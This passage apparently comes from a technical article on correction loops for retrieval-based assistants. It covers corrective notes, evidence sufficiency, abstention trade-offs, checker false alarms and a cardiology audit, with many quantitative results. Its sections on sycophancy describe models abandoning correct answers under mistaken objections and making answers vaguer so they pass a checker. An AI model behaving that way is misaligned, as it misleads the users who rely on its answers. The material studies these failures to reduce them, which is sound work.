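| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |

The wrong draft made the smaller models perform much worse and the strongest ones only slightly worse. In Game of 24, where the researchers could compare the structure of solutions, attempts made with the wrong draft were structurally closer to it than attempts made without it.

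Cheng and colleagues then told the open models plainly that the draft was wrong and warned them not to copy it. Accuracy still fell on every kind of task except MMLU, a multiple-choice test that depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. MMLU is also the closest of their tests to factual question answering. Without the warning, it had shown some of the largest drops, with Qwen3-32B falling from 70.6% to 40.5%. A clear label may therefore be enough to protect a factual answer, though labels are unusually helpful in multiple choice because they rule out an option.

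Unlabelled wrong answers in the conversation can make a model's later answers worse. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted such answers as if the model had given them. Strong models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 38% worse in maths and 40% worse in coding, and in tests on smaller models the loss grew as the mistake appeared more often. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's final success rate was 90% when the researchers removed its earlier replies from the conversation and 69% when they left them in.

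A corrective note may not be enough if the earlier conversation stays in context. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) examines models that had given in to a user's false claim. Instructions to disregard the claim or check the facts often failed while the conversation remained in place. Deleting the conversation restored the right behaviour in all 14 cases, and replacing it with a neutral summary did so in 11.

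If the model starts completely afresh, however, it doesn't know what it has already tried. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) cites an experiment on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling other software. Deleting a failed step and retrying from a clean context led to the most repeats of the failed call and did not raise the success rate. The refund assistant could likewise repeat "30 days", because it would be answering the same question with no memory of its first answer.

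A middle course is to drop the full draft and send the question, the evidence and a note that quotes only the faulty claim. This works only if the note is specific. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that a model could often answer a follow-up message without its earlier reply if the message contained concrete feedback, but not if the message merely pointed back at the reply. A note like "Check your answer" would therefore fail, because the model would have no answer to check.

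For a one-sentence answer about a deadline, I expect leaving the draft out of the request to be the better default, but none of these experiments tested it on answers checked against a page. If nine of a long answer's ten claims are sound, rewriting it from scratch could introduce errors into any of those nine. In that case, the request can include the draft with a clear label, or the software can ask the model for one replacement sentence and insert it into the draft.

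### Two notes for the refund case

A weak note for the assistant's first answer would be:

> Your answer may be incorrect. Please check it and try again.

It gives the model nothing to look for and no hint that the page might not settle the question. A stronger note would be:

> Your last answer included the claim "You can request a refund within 30 days of purchase." The refund policy does not support this. Its only time limit is in this sentence: "We pay approved refunds within ten working days." That is the shop's deadline for paying refunds, not the customer's deadline for requesting one. Correct only the claim about the customer's deadline. If the policy does not give one, say so.

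This version deals in advance with the mistake that the assistant went on to make. The evidence for its parts is uneven:

| Feature of the strong note | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|
| Explains what is wrong | Yes. It helped in the tests by Don-Yehiya and colleagues and Jin and colleagues, but in only one of the four puzzles used by Stechly and colleagues. |
| Quotes the unsupported claim | Partly. Jin and colleagues marked the faulty words in answers about images, which worked slightly better than a generic note. |
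| Cites the relevant passage | Not separately in any of these studies. |
| Limits the edit | Only as part of a larger method. Zhao and colleagues had the model repair selected claims, but did not test the limit by itself. |
| Permits abstention | Not separately. Prasad and colleagues let Gemma retract a flagged claim, but did not report results for a note without that option. |

Two of these features could backfire. Quoting "30 days" puts the wrong number back into the prompt, and citing the sentence about payment adds another number that the model could misuse, so the note also explains what the ten days refer to. A developer can check whether either feature backfires by testing the note with and without each sentence.

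A detailed note also does more damage than a vague one if the checker has misread the page. The word-for-word quotation test described earlier can at least catch a misquoted sentence before the note goes out.

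## Can a retry help when the sources lack the answer?

In the refund case, the best possible rewrite is "the policy doesn't give a deadline". The 14-day deadline is in the terms of sale, which nobody loaded into the assistant. If the terms had been in the shop's database and the search had missed them, a new search could have found the deadline. A system that retries therefore needs some way to determine why the answer was ungrounded.

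### Three ways to end up with "30 days"

| What went wrong | Where the 14-day deadline was | What can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The model misused the right passage | In the prompt | A rewrite |
| The search missed the right passage | In the shop's database, but not in the prompt | A new search, then a new draft |
| No source contains the answer | Nowhere the assistant can look | An abstention or a person |

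If the deadline isn't in the prompt, a rewrite can remove the false claim, but it can supply the true deadline only by luck. If the deadline isn't in the database either, searching more widely can do harm, because a web search might return another shop's 30-day policy and make the hallucination look grounded.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which draws on more than 150 papers, attributes 12.7% of failures in search-based assistants to answers missing from the knowledge base. It describes this problem as widespread in deployments but nearly absent from benchmarks, which are usually designed on the assumption that the knowledge base contains the answer.

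A developer who has the correct answers can work out afterwards where a failure occurred. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) checks whether the search found the right source, whether the relevant text reached the prompt, and whether the model then answered correctly. The second check catches passages that the search found but the software left out of the prompt, for example to save space. *RAGExplorer* (2026) automates a similar series of checks, but it also needs the correct answers, which a live assistant doesn't have.

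A search can return a document that contains the answer without the model ever reading it. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) tested two models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, on hard research questions with a search tool. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of answer-bearing documents found by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (95% interval −5.0 to 6.0). Even with the right page at the top of the first results, the models opened a decisive source in only 36–46% of runs. Putting the decisive passage directly in the prompt raised accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for Nemotron, compared with an uninformative passage. Even then, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer in 19 of 51 runs. Developers should therefore log the text that reaches the prompt as well as the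 list of search results.

### Judging whether the evidence is enough

Without a reference answer, a system can still ask whether the supplied text answers the question at all. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, gave this idea a definition. For a question $Q$ and supplied text $C$,

$$C \text{ is sufficient for } Q \iff \text{some } A' \text{ is a plausible answer to } Q \text{ given } C$$

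Sufficiency depends only on the question and the text, whereas the checker tests a particular answer. The refund page is therefore insufficient whatever the assistant writes. An outdated page that gives a 60-day deadline would be sufficient, because the definition doesn't require the text to be true.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. Joren and colleagues also found that giving models sources makes them abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without sources and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Some of that drop is desirable because the sources did answer some questions, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the sources were insufficient.

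Another 2024 method acts on a similar judgement before the model writes anything. Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, start with ordinary retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents found by a search, and add a grading step:

1. A small model scores how relevant each document is to the question.
2. If at least one score is above an upper threshold, the grade is "Correct", and the software keeps only the relevant parts of the documents.
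3. If every score is below a lower threshold, the grade is "Incorrect". The software discards the documents and searches the web.
4. Anything in between is "Ambiguous", and the software combines both kinds of material.
5. The main model answers from the result.

With a LLaMA 2 model, this raised accuracy on questions about obscure subjects from 50.5% to 54.9%. But the last step always runs, so the method has no way to abstain.

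It also grades relevance, and a relevant page can still lack the answer. The refund page is highly relevant to a question about refund deadlines and would probably earn a "Correct". Yalavarthi (2026) rebuilt the system with free components in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* and examined nine of its gradings, in which the grader seemed mostly to match names. On questions about religion, its most common grade was "Correct", yet only 5% of the final answers were right, possibly because the documents were about the right subject but didn't mention its religion.

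Newer systems try to identify the missing fact. *S2G-RAG* (2026) uses a judge to decide whether the evidence is sufficient. If it isn't, the judge describes what is missing, and that description guides the next search. In one test, the judge accepted 6.4% of insufficient evidence and rejected 31.6% of sufficient evidence.

*Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) describes CERTIFY, which splits a question into the facts it requires and searches for each one. For example, "Do headphones have a longer refund deadline than speakers?" requires two deadlines. A model that judges a page as a whole might accept one that discusses both products but gives only one deadline. CERTIFY answers only if it can link every necessary fact to a passage about the right subject. Otherwise it abstains and names what is missing.

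To test this, Zhang and Sun paired each answerable question with a copy whose evidence was missing from the collection. The table shows the percentage of these unanswerable copies that each system answered anyway, on two sets of questions that require several facts.

| System | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 32.8 | 20.7 |
| Repeated searching | 83.1 | 67.2 |
| S2G-RAG | 22.5 | 9.4 |
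| CERTIFY | 8.2 | 7.6 |

Repeated searching without a sufficiency check did far worse than a single search, because the system usually ended up answering anyway. All four systems used Qwen3-8B, a small model, so the gaps may be narrower with stronger models.

### Correcting the evidence but not the answer

A system can also retry by changing the evidence, without sending the answering model a corrective note. In *T-SMART*, Delgado, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested three loops of this kind on the same 746 multiple-choice questions about series of measurements, such as whether a series contains a trend. The language model chooses an analysis, conventional programs do the calculations, and the model uses the results to pick an answer.

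| Loop | What it does | Times triggered | Answers fixed | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute-once | Chooses a different analysis if the results are incomplete | 0 | – | – |
| Refine | Adds a second analysis if the evidence scores poorly | 0 | – | – |
| Propose | Lets the model choose further analyses from a fixed list | 120 | 6 | 8 |

The only loop that ran lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, which is well within chance (p = 0.79). With 14 changed outcomes, an exact test would need a split of at least 12 to 2 to reach significance, so the comparison could detect only a large effect. Delgado and colleagues say the lack of evidence for an effect does not show that there is none. The conditions for rerouting and refining never arose, so the zeros are not evidence about whether either works.

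T-SMART always had the data it needed, so these loops dealt with poor evidence rather than a missing source. Still, the eight spoiled answers show that a retry can cause correction harm even without a corrective note. The Advanced Photon Source's assistant broadened its searches and also showed no clear gain.

### Why asking again can produce another invention

When the evidence contains no deadline, a working checker will reject every deadline the model gives, and only an abstention can pass. A corrective note that only calls for a correct answer encourages the model to try another deadline.

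The checker can make this worse by rejecting abstentions. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested RAGAS faithfulness, a standard score for how much of an answer the evidence supports. The score counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported because the evidence doesn't contain that sentence. A loop built on this score could reject the right response and ask the model for another. The checker should treat an abstention such as "the page doesn't give a deadline" as a claim about the page and test it with a sufficiency check.

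Leaving the rejected answer in the conversation can also discourage abstention. Pagadala and colleagues gave models passages that were on topic but lacked the answer, and inserted the model's own earlier wrong answer as a confident statement. Gemma's abstention rate fell by 31.9 points. Of the 383 questions on which Gemma had abstained without that statement, it now:

- abstained again on 190
- repeated the wrong answer on 160
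- gave a different wrong answer on 31
- failed to produce a usable response on 2

By contrast, when a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, the abstention rate rose by 41 points for gpt-oss and 21 for Qwen3.5, but hardly changed for Gemma. Nemotron almost never abstained under any wording. Neither version of the conversation included a corrective note that the model's answer was wrong, so the effects in a retry loop could be smaller.

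More background can raise a model's confidence without making the question answerable. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B answered questions that required three linked facts. When it had only two of them, its average confidence was 0.71, but it succeeded about 6% of the time. A retry that adds three more pages about how the shop pays refunds carries the same risk.

### Will a model abstain if the prompt allows it?

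Models will mostly admit that the sources lack an answer when the gap is plain. Mohammadi asked two models three-part questions and supplied text that often covered only some of the parts. Mohammadi also tested an extra sentence instructing the models to answer only from the text and to say when it didn't cover a part. With that sentence, unsupported claims on the uncovered parts fell from 71% to 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 90% to 6% for Llama 3.1 8B. A stricter judge put the final figures at 2% and 9%.

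Most of the remaining errors overstated what the text did cover. For example, "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". The stricter judge found added claims like this in 17% of Claude's covered parts and 19% of Llama's. The pilot had only 30 cases, but the drop in invented answers is too large to be due to chance.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, found the same willingness to abstain in three small models. When the answer was missing and the prompt permitted abstention, they answered at most 1% of questions, but they answered 41.6% when one passage contained a planted wrong answer. A 60-day deadline on an outdated page poses the same problem. The page appears to answer the question, so nothing prompts the model to abstain, and a sufficiency check would pass.

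Recent large models are less reliable when they have no text to check. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, always with an option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the options, abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63% across models. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant for just two models. The models had to realise from memory that every option was wrong, which is much harder than noticing that a page gives no deadline.

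All three studies measured first answers. They don't show whether a model abstains as readily after a checker has rejected its previous attempt.

### What abstaining costs

Letting models abstain also loses some good answers. In Setiawan's tests, it lowered the share of answerable questions that the models answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. Per 100 questions, the models gave roughly six fewer right answers and seven fewer wrong ones. In Mohammadi's pilot, Llama 3.1 8B withheld 7% of the parts that its text covered.

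Joren and colleagues warn against abstaining whenever the evidence is insufficient, because the models they tested still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly, partly from memory and partly by guessing. A policy that accepts only grounded answers would reject these correct answers anyway, so its designers have already accepted losing them.

Zhang and Sun's MuSiQue results show how large the trade-off can be. The table, calculated from the published rates, compares CERTIFY with Search-R1, a model trained to search and answer.

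| Outcome | CERTIFY | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, per 1,000 answerable questions | 284 | 457 |
| Wrong, per 1,000 answerable questions | 96 | 448 |
| No answer, per 1,000 answerable questions | 620 | 95 |
| Answered anyway, per 1,000 unanswerable questions | 76 | 815 |

CERTIFY failed to answer more than three-fifths of the questions it could have answered. Which system is better depends on how often customers ask questions that the sources can't answer. If $u$ is the share of unanswerable questions, $a$ the share of answerable ones a system gets right, and $b$ the share of unanswerable ones on which it abstains, the share it handles correctly is

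$$S = (1-u)a + ub$$

CERTIFY scores higher when

$$0.284(1-u) + 0.924u > 0.457(1-u) + 0.185u$$

which is true when $u$ is above about 19%. The formula treats a needless abstention as being just as bad as a wrong answer. For a refund deadline, a wrong answer is usually worse, since the customer may act on it, so abstaining would pay off at a lower share.

### Choosing the action

A policy can look for the cause by first checking whether the text in the prompt is sufficient. If it is, the policy has the model rewrite its answer. If not, the policy searches for the missing fact and checks again. Each check should assess the text itself, not whether the search returned the expected document. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) found that when a search returned none of the documents labelled as relevant, 28–72% of the results still contained the answer, depending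 on the search system.

A failed search doesn't prove that the answer is absent from the sources. A shop with only a few policy pages can avoid most of this uncertainty by putting all of them in the prompt.

| Cause | How the system can tell | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The model misused a passage in the prompt | The prompt contains an answer, but the model's answer doesn't match it | Rewrite, with a corrective note that cites the passage |
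| The software left a retrieved passage out of the prompt | The passage is in the search log but not in the prompt | Add the passage and draft again |
| The search missed the passage | The prompt is insufficient, but a search for the missing fact finds a passage | Draft again from the new passage |
| No source seems to contain the answer | The evidence is still insufficient after the new search | Abstain and name the missing fact, or escalate |
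| A source is wrong or out of date | Passages disagree, or a page is past its review date | Escalate, and have someone correct the source |

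## What happens when the checker is wrong?

Suppose the refund page did tell customers to request a refund within 14 days. The assistant answers, "You have two weeks," but the checker finds no mention of weeks on the page and rejects the answer. The model then receives a corrective note about an error it didn't make. It may change "two weeks" to "14 days", which does no harm. But it may also misinterpret the note as referring to some other time limit and switch to the ten working days, so the false alarm turns a right answer into a wrong one. When the checker instead accepts a wrong answer, the error is harder to notice because it triggers neither a retry nor an escalation.

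### The cardiology audit

Most studies of checking loops trust the checker's verdicts. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid instead audited by hand every claim that their checker rejected on its first pass. They describe the audit in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (ESC stands for the European Society of Cardiology). They wrote 160 questions, 100 of them about patients from published case reports, and ran each through the same loop:

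1. GPT-5.4 answers from memory, without seeing the guidelines.
2. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, splits the answer into claims.
3. For each claim that a guideline could settle, a search retrieves five passages.
4. GPT-4.1-mini judges the claim "supported", "refuted" or "unverifiable".
5. GPT-5.4 rewrites the answer to fix the refuted claims, and the system checks it again, for up to three rounds of correction.

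Running each of the four search settings three times produced 1,920 final answers. The checker refuted 606 claims on the first pass, and the audit sorted them into four groups.

| What the audit found | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guidelines | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agrees with the guidelines, so the checker was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| An outside source supports the claim, and the guidelines don't contradict it | 50 | 8% |
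| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Masimov and colleagues count only the top row as true hallucinations. Its share ranged from 44.7% to 50.6% across the search settings, and was highest when the search covered only the relevant section of the relevant guideline. Under the broad definition, which includes any claim the evidence doesn't support, the bottom two rows also count, and 61% of the rejections were right. The remaining 39% are false alarms under either definition. That figure is uncertain because a clinician confirmed the hallucination labels but, as far as the paper describes, not the false-alarm labels. A second model also rejected 113 of the 235 claims labeled as false alarms, so some of them may have been real errors.

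The checker accepted about 14,300 claims on the first pass, so its 235 false alarms amount to less than 2% of the correct claims. They still make up a large share of the rejections because correct claims were much more common than wrong ones. A support assistant that reads the refund page before it answers should hallucinate less than a model working from memory, so with the same checker, an even larger share of the rejections would be mistaken.

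The same claim often appeared under several settings or in several runs. Grouping the repeats leaves 59 distinct hallucinated claims and 75 distinct false alarms, with these outcomes:

| Outcome | Hallucinated claims | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The final claim was correct | 38 | 18 |
| Rewriting weakened the claim | 8 | 17 |
| Rewriting introduced an error | 4 | 15 |
| The model kept the claim unchanged | 1 | 12 |
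| The checker still rejected the claim at the end | 6 | 8 |
| The outcome varied between runs or settings | 2 | 5 |

Correction fixed 64% of the hallucinated claims and spoiled 20% of the correct ones that the checker had rejected. The rewriting request may explain some of the damage. It listed each rejected claim with the checker's one-sentence reason and asked GPT-5.4 to fix those problems and keep everything else. The request, as the paper describes it, included no guideline passages, so GPT-5.4 apparently couldn't check whether an objection was right. A loop that resends the evidence gives the model a chance to check.

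### Did the loop remove nine errors in ten?

Masimov and colleagues conclude that their loop cut hallucinated content "by roughly an order of magnitude", from 284 hallucinations to 32 final answers with a genuine error. This compares a number of claims with a number of answers. The 32 answers contained 49 genuine errors, so errors fell by 83%, from 284 to 49. Of those 49, 26 were original hallucinations that the loop had failed to fix, 17 (35%) came from correction itself, and six were version mismatches and new errors. The checker was also still rejecting 27 claims that had been correct all along.

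The count of 49 includes only claims that the checker still rejected when the loop ended. A retry-then-escalate policy would have sent those answers to a person. The errors that would reach a reader are the ones the checker accepted, and the study measured those only with a small sample. The clinician judged 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five wrong. After weighting for how they had drawn the sample, the researchers put the miss rate at 3.2%, or about 452 wrong claims among all those accepted, with a 95% interval from 95 to 963. Adding these misses to both sides of the comparison gives a much smaller improvement:

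| Missed errors | Errors before | Errors after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None counted | 284 | 49 | 83% |
| 95 | 379 | 144 | 62% |
| 452 | 736 | 501 | 32% |
| 963 | 1,247 | 1,012 | 19% |

The calculation assumes that rewriting did not change the missed errors. It may also overestimate how well the loop works, because the paper reports 44 instances of correction harm and only 17 of them are among the 49 remaining errors. The other 27 may have passed the final check.

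The system wrote its first answers from memory and used the guidelines only in the loop. Some of the improvement therefore comes from having evidence at all, and an assistant that already answers from a source text would improve less.

### A thousand answers

The audit's rates can be used to estimate when a loop does more good than harm. If 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, the checker catches 80 of them and wrongly rejects 90 of the 900 good answers. (The audit's 235 false alarms affected at most 12% of its 1,920 answers, so wrongly rejecting 10% of good answers is realistic.) Of the answers sent back, the model repairs 64% of the hallucinated ones and spoils 20% of the good ones.

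| Group | Wrong answers at the end |
|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers that the checker missed | 20 |
| Hallucinated answers that the model failed to repair | 29 |
| Good answers that the model spoiled | 18 |
| Total | 67 |

The loop removed a third of the wrong answers, even though more than half of the rejections were mistaken. But 18 customers who would have received a right answer no longer get one. This count uses every answer as it stands after correction, though in practice the policy would escalate those that the checker still rejects.

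Let $h$ be the share of answers that are hallucinated, $r$ the share of these that the checker catches, and $f$ the share of good answers that it wrongly rejects. As in the two-rate model of self-correction, $c$ and $g$ are the shares fixed and spoiled, but here they apply only to rejected answers. The share of wrong answers at the end is

$$W = h - hrc + (1-h)fg$$

The loop breaks even when the repairs equal the spoiled answers:

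$$f^* = \frac{hrc}{(1-h)g} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.64}{0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 28\%$$

| Good answers wrongly rejected | Rejections that are right | Wrong answers at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 52 |
| 5% | 64% | 58 |
| 10% | 47% | 67 |
| 20% | 31% | 85 |
| 28% | 24% | 100 |
| 40% | 18% | 121 |

At the break-even point, only 24% of rejections are right. That figure equals $g/(c+g)$, so it depends only on how the model responds to the notes. A developer can estimate it from a few hundred rejected answers without knowing the overall hallucination rate. If the model spoiled 40% of good answers instead of 20%, 38% of rejections would have to be right to break even.

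The tolerable false-alarm rate falls as the assistant improves. If the assistant hallucinates 20 answers per 1,000 instead of 100, the loop breaks even when the checker wrongly rejects 5% of good answers. At the original 10%, the loop would repair 10 answers and spoil about 20, raising the total from 20 wrong answers to 29.

### Why a passing answer can still be wrong

Between 85% and 95% of the cardiology loops ended with no rejected claims. Some of those answers were right, but others passed because the checker missed an error, and each retry is another chance for it to miss one.

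An answer can also pass the checker by becoming vaguer. After repeated objections, the assistant might replace "You can request a refund within 30 days" with "Refund requests may be subject to a time limit." The new sentence doesn't contradict the page, but it no longer tells the customer how long they have. In the audit, 11 of the 18 distinct claims that only an outside source supported ended up weaker.

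The outcome also depends on what counts as passing. The cardiology loop rewrote only refuted claims and let "unverifiable" ones through. Under that rule, the original "30 days" answer would have passed, because the refund page contains no deadline that could contradict it. A checker that requires support would reject that answer, but would also reject more good answers whose evidence the search failed to find.

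Replacing a rejected claim with a sentence from the source can also fail. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compares three ways of handling a rejected claim: deleting it, replacing it with a source sentence, and rewriting it. In one case, the claim was that a restaurant's ambience was classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements. The software replaced it with a source sentence about the menu being "too scattered and overwhelming", which was grounded but unrelated to ambience.

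Deletion reduced hallucination the most, as judged by three models, but it left only 64% of the text, compared with 80% after rewriting.

### How accurate are current checkers?

The standard public test for checkers is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. Its score, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Random guessing scores 50%.

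In *HalluGuard* (2025), the specialised checker MiniCheck-7B scored 77.4% and the general model Qwen3-32B scored 77.6%. A year later, the best published system on the leaderboard scored 79.45%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) combined three models and reached 79.51%, a statistical tie. Average scores have therefore risen slowly, and results still differ widely between datasets. GauntletScore's range from 60% on ExpertQA to 91% on REVEAL.

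Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes a checker makes. Used alone, two of the models in GauntletScore each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If 100 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, such a checker would catch 67 of them and wrongly reject 99 supported ones, so 40% of its rejections would be right. That is close to the cardiology figure, though the two checkers differ in how often they accept supported claims and catch unsupported ones.

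False alarms are a bigger problem in longer answers. If a checker accepts each good claim 89% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, an answer with six claims, all good, passes with probability $0.89^6 \approx 0.50$, so half of such answers would go back to the model. If the checker accepted each good claim 98% of the time, 11% would go back.

Mulakkayala and colleagues found a similar precision on RAGTruth, a set of answers in which people marked the unsupported passages. At the normal threshold, their claim checker caught 86% of the hallucinated claims, but only 40% of the claims it rejected matched a marked passage. A much stricter threshold for rejecting claims raised precision only to 46% and lowered the share of hallucinations caught to 79%.

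In their two-stage system, a detector selected suspicious answers for the claim checker to examine. The detector wrongly selected 176 clean answers, and the system edited 83.5% of those. It left the other 1,581 clean answers alone, so it edited about 8% of all clean answers. Nobody knows how many of these edits did damage, because the automatic judges agreed poorly with the human labels. According to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), RAGTruth's human labels also miss many hallucinated passages, so some apparent false alarms are correct rejections.

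Scores on made-up errors say little about performance on real ones. In Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, a detector trained on labelled examples scored 99.6% on hallucinations that a model had written on request. On hallucinations that arose naturally, it scored 66–69%. (The score is F1, which combines the share of rejections that are right with the share of hallucinations caught.)

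OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails*, a tutorial on building a checker for support answers, reports a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 1.00 on conversations that GPT-4o generated, but neither score measures the share of hallucinations caught. The code treats accurate answers as the positive class, so the recall means that the checker accepted every sentence from an accurate answer. If 97% of the test sentences came from accurate answers, a checker that approved everything would get the same scores.

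A checker can also reject a right answer for the wrong reason, or reject a wrong answer with a bad explanation. In an example from the tutorial's prompt, the policy gives full refunds up to 30 days after an order and half refunds from day 31 to day 60. The assistant refuses any refund on an order from the last 60 days. The sample verdict correctly rejects this answer, but its explanation is that orders from the last 60 days get a partial refund. A corrective note based on that explanation could cost a customer on day 20 half her refund.

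### Do models give in to mistaken objections?

The 20% spoiling rate in the cardiology audit comes from one model and one style of note. Other recent experiments show that the rate varies widely and that letting the model reason before it answers helps.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, told four small open models, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after every answer to a set of multiple-choice questions. With room for a full reply, the models abandoned between 3.6% and 19.7% of their right answers and corrected between 34% and 50% of their wrong ones. On one test, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers when it had 96 tokens (word fragments) for its reply and 43% when it had 1,024. The share of right answers it abandoned also rose, from 8% to 14%. A retry that demands a one-line answer may therefore lose most of the benefit of a correct objection. Telling the model not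 to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect in a test with short replies.

Other studies found worse results. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested a chemistry model that could see its previous answer but not its earlier reasoning. When told it was wrong, the model abandoned 22–32% of its right answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. At its final training stage, this would lower its accuracy from 42% to about 32%. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of conversational question answering, found that empty challenges turned correct answers into wrong ones, while neither challenges nor repeated questions corrected wrong answers.

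Larger models differ in how they react. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) disputed models' answers to arithmetic problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and when it did, it usually ended on the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Haiku abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones.

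The wording of an objection also matters, and its effect varies by model. Huang and Zhang found that, on moral questions without an agreed right answer, GPT-5-mini often changed its verdict when the user stated the opposite view but rarely when the user only expressed doubt. Other models did the reverse. A developer who has tested a model with "Are you sure?" therefore can't assume that it will keep a correct answer when a note wrongly claims a specific error. None of these experiments tested a detailed but mistaken note with the evidence in the prompt, which is the situation a support assistant would face.

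Programming offers a closer parallel because the feedback there is specific. *ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 182 coding problems, and the model solved about 114 (62.7%) at the first attempt. One standard correction loop gave misleading feedback on correct code in 113 problems, yet the success rate rose to 69.9%. Another gave misleading feedback in 105 problems, and the success rate fell to 55.6%, so the number of false alarms alone doesn't determine the damage.

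ExeCRE addresses this problem by withholding doubtful feedback. It generates ten simple reference programs, runs them on hundreds of random inputs and estimates which are reliable from the patterns of agreement among their outputs. If none is reliable enough, it ignores them all and relies on the tests supplied with the problem. The number of problems with misleading feedback fell to 14, and the success rate rose to 72.8%. Although ordinary text can't be run like a program, a checker of text likewise shouldn't trigger a rewrite when its grounds for objecting are weak.

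### Adding a second checker

An obvious safeguard is to let a second model confirm each rejection before the answer goes back. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rejudge the 606 rejected claims with the same prompt and passages. It confirmed 82% of the true hallucinations and 48% of the false alarms. Applying those rates to the thousand answers gives:

| | One checker | Both must reject |
|---|---|---|
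| Hallucinated answers sent back | 80 | 66 |
| Good answers sent back | 90 | 43 |
| Answers repaired | 51 | 42 |
| Answers spoiled | 18 | 9 |
| Wrong answers at the end | 66.8 | 66.5 |

The second checker halves the correction harm, but the number of repairs it loses nearly equals the number of harms it prevents. It still sends 61 fewer answers through a retry, and fewer customers lose a right answer. The 906 judgements in the study cost $6.34, or 0.7 cents each, and only rejected claims need one. The second checker, GPT-5.4, had also written the original answers, so it may have shared some of their mistakes. A model from another company might do better.

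Hobbs and Hinson found the same trade-off. GauntletScore counts evidence against a claim only if two models agree. Compared with its strictest model alone, it accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims and caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. The overall scores were statistically tied. GauntletScore also needed its slower, more expensive third model for about four claims in five.

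A second checker could instead look for errors among accepted claims. GPT-5.4 disputed 11 of 300 such claims, and the clinician found that three of the 11 were wrong. That rate of 27% is barely above the break-even of 24%, so sending disputed claims back for rewriting would gain almost nothing. The clinician's sample included every disputed claim but fewer than a third of the others. After weighting for this, the 300 claims contain about 9.5 errors, and GPT-5.4 disputed three of them, or roughly a third. Masimov and colleagues suggest that requiring both models to accept a claim would have caught four of the five errors in the sample, but that figure is unweighted and includes an error that GPT-5.4 called "unverifiable". Rejecting every claim with that verdict would probably add many false alarms.

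A simple program might catch more of the misses. Four of the five errors changed a number or the strength of a recommendation. One, for example, gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. Masimov and colleagues propose comparing these details directly. This would not catch the "ten working days" error, which attaches the right number to the wrong subject.

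### Checking more than once

Repeating a check adds little if the checker reads the same passages and gives the same verdict, so changing the passages is more useful. The cardiology audit checked the same first answers under all four search settings, so it shows what happens if the policy acts only when several settings lead to a rejection.

| Settings that must lead to a rejection | Distinct claims rejected | Rejections that are right | Known hallucinations caught |
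|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 160 | 37% | 59 of 59 |
| At least 2 | 110 | 42% | 46 of 59 |
| At least 3 | 75 | 51% | 38 of 59 |
| All 4 | 55 | 56% | 31 of 59 |

The perfect score in the top row is guaranteed, because the audit could find only hallucinations that at least one setting had flagged.

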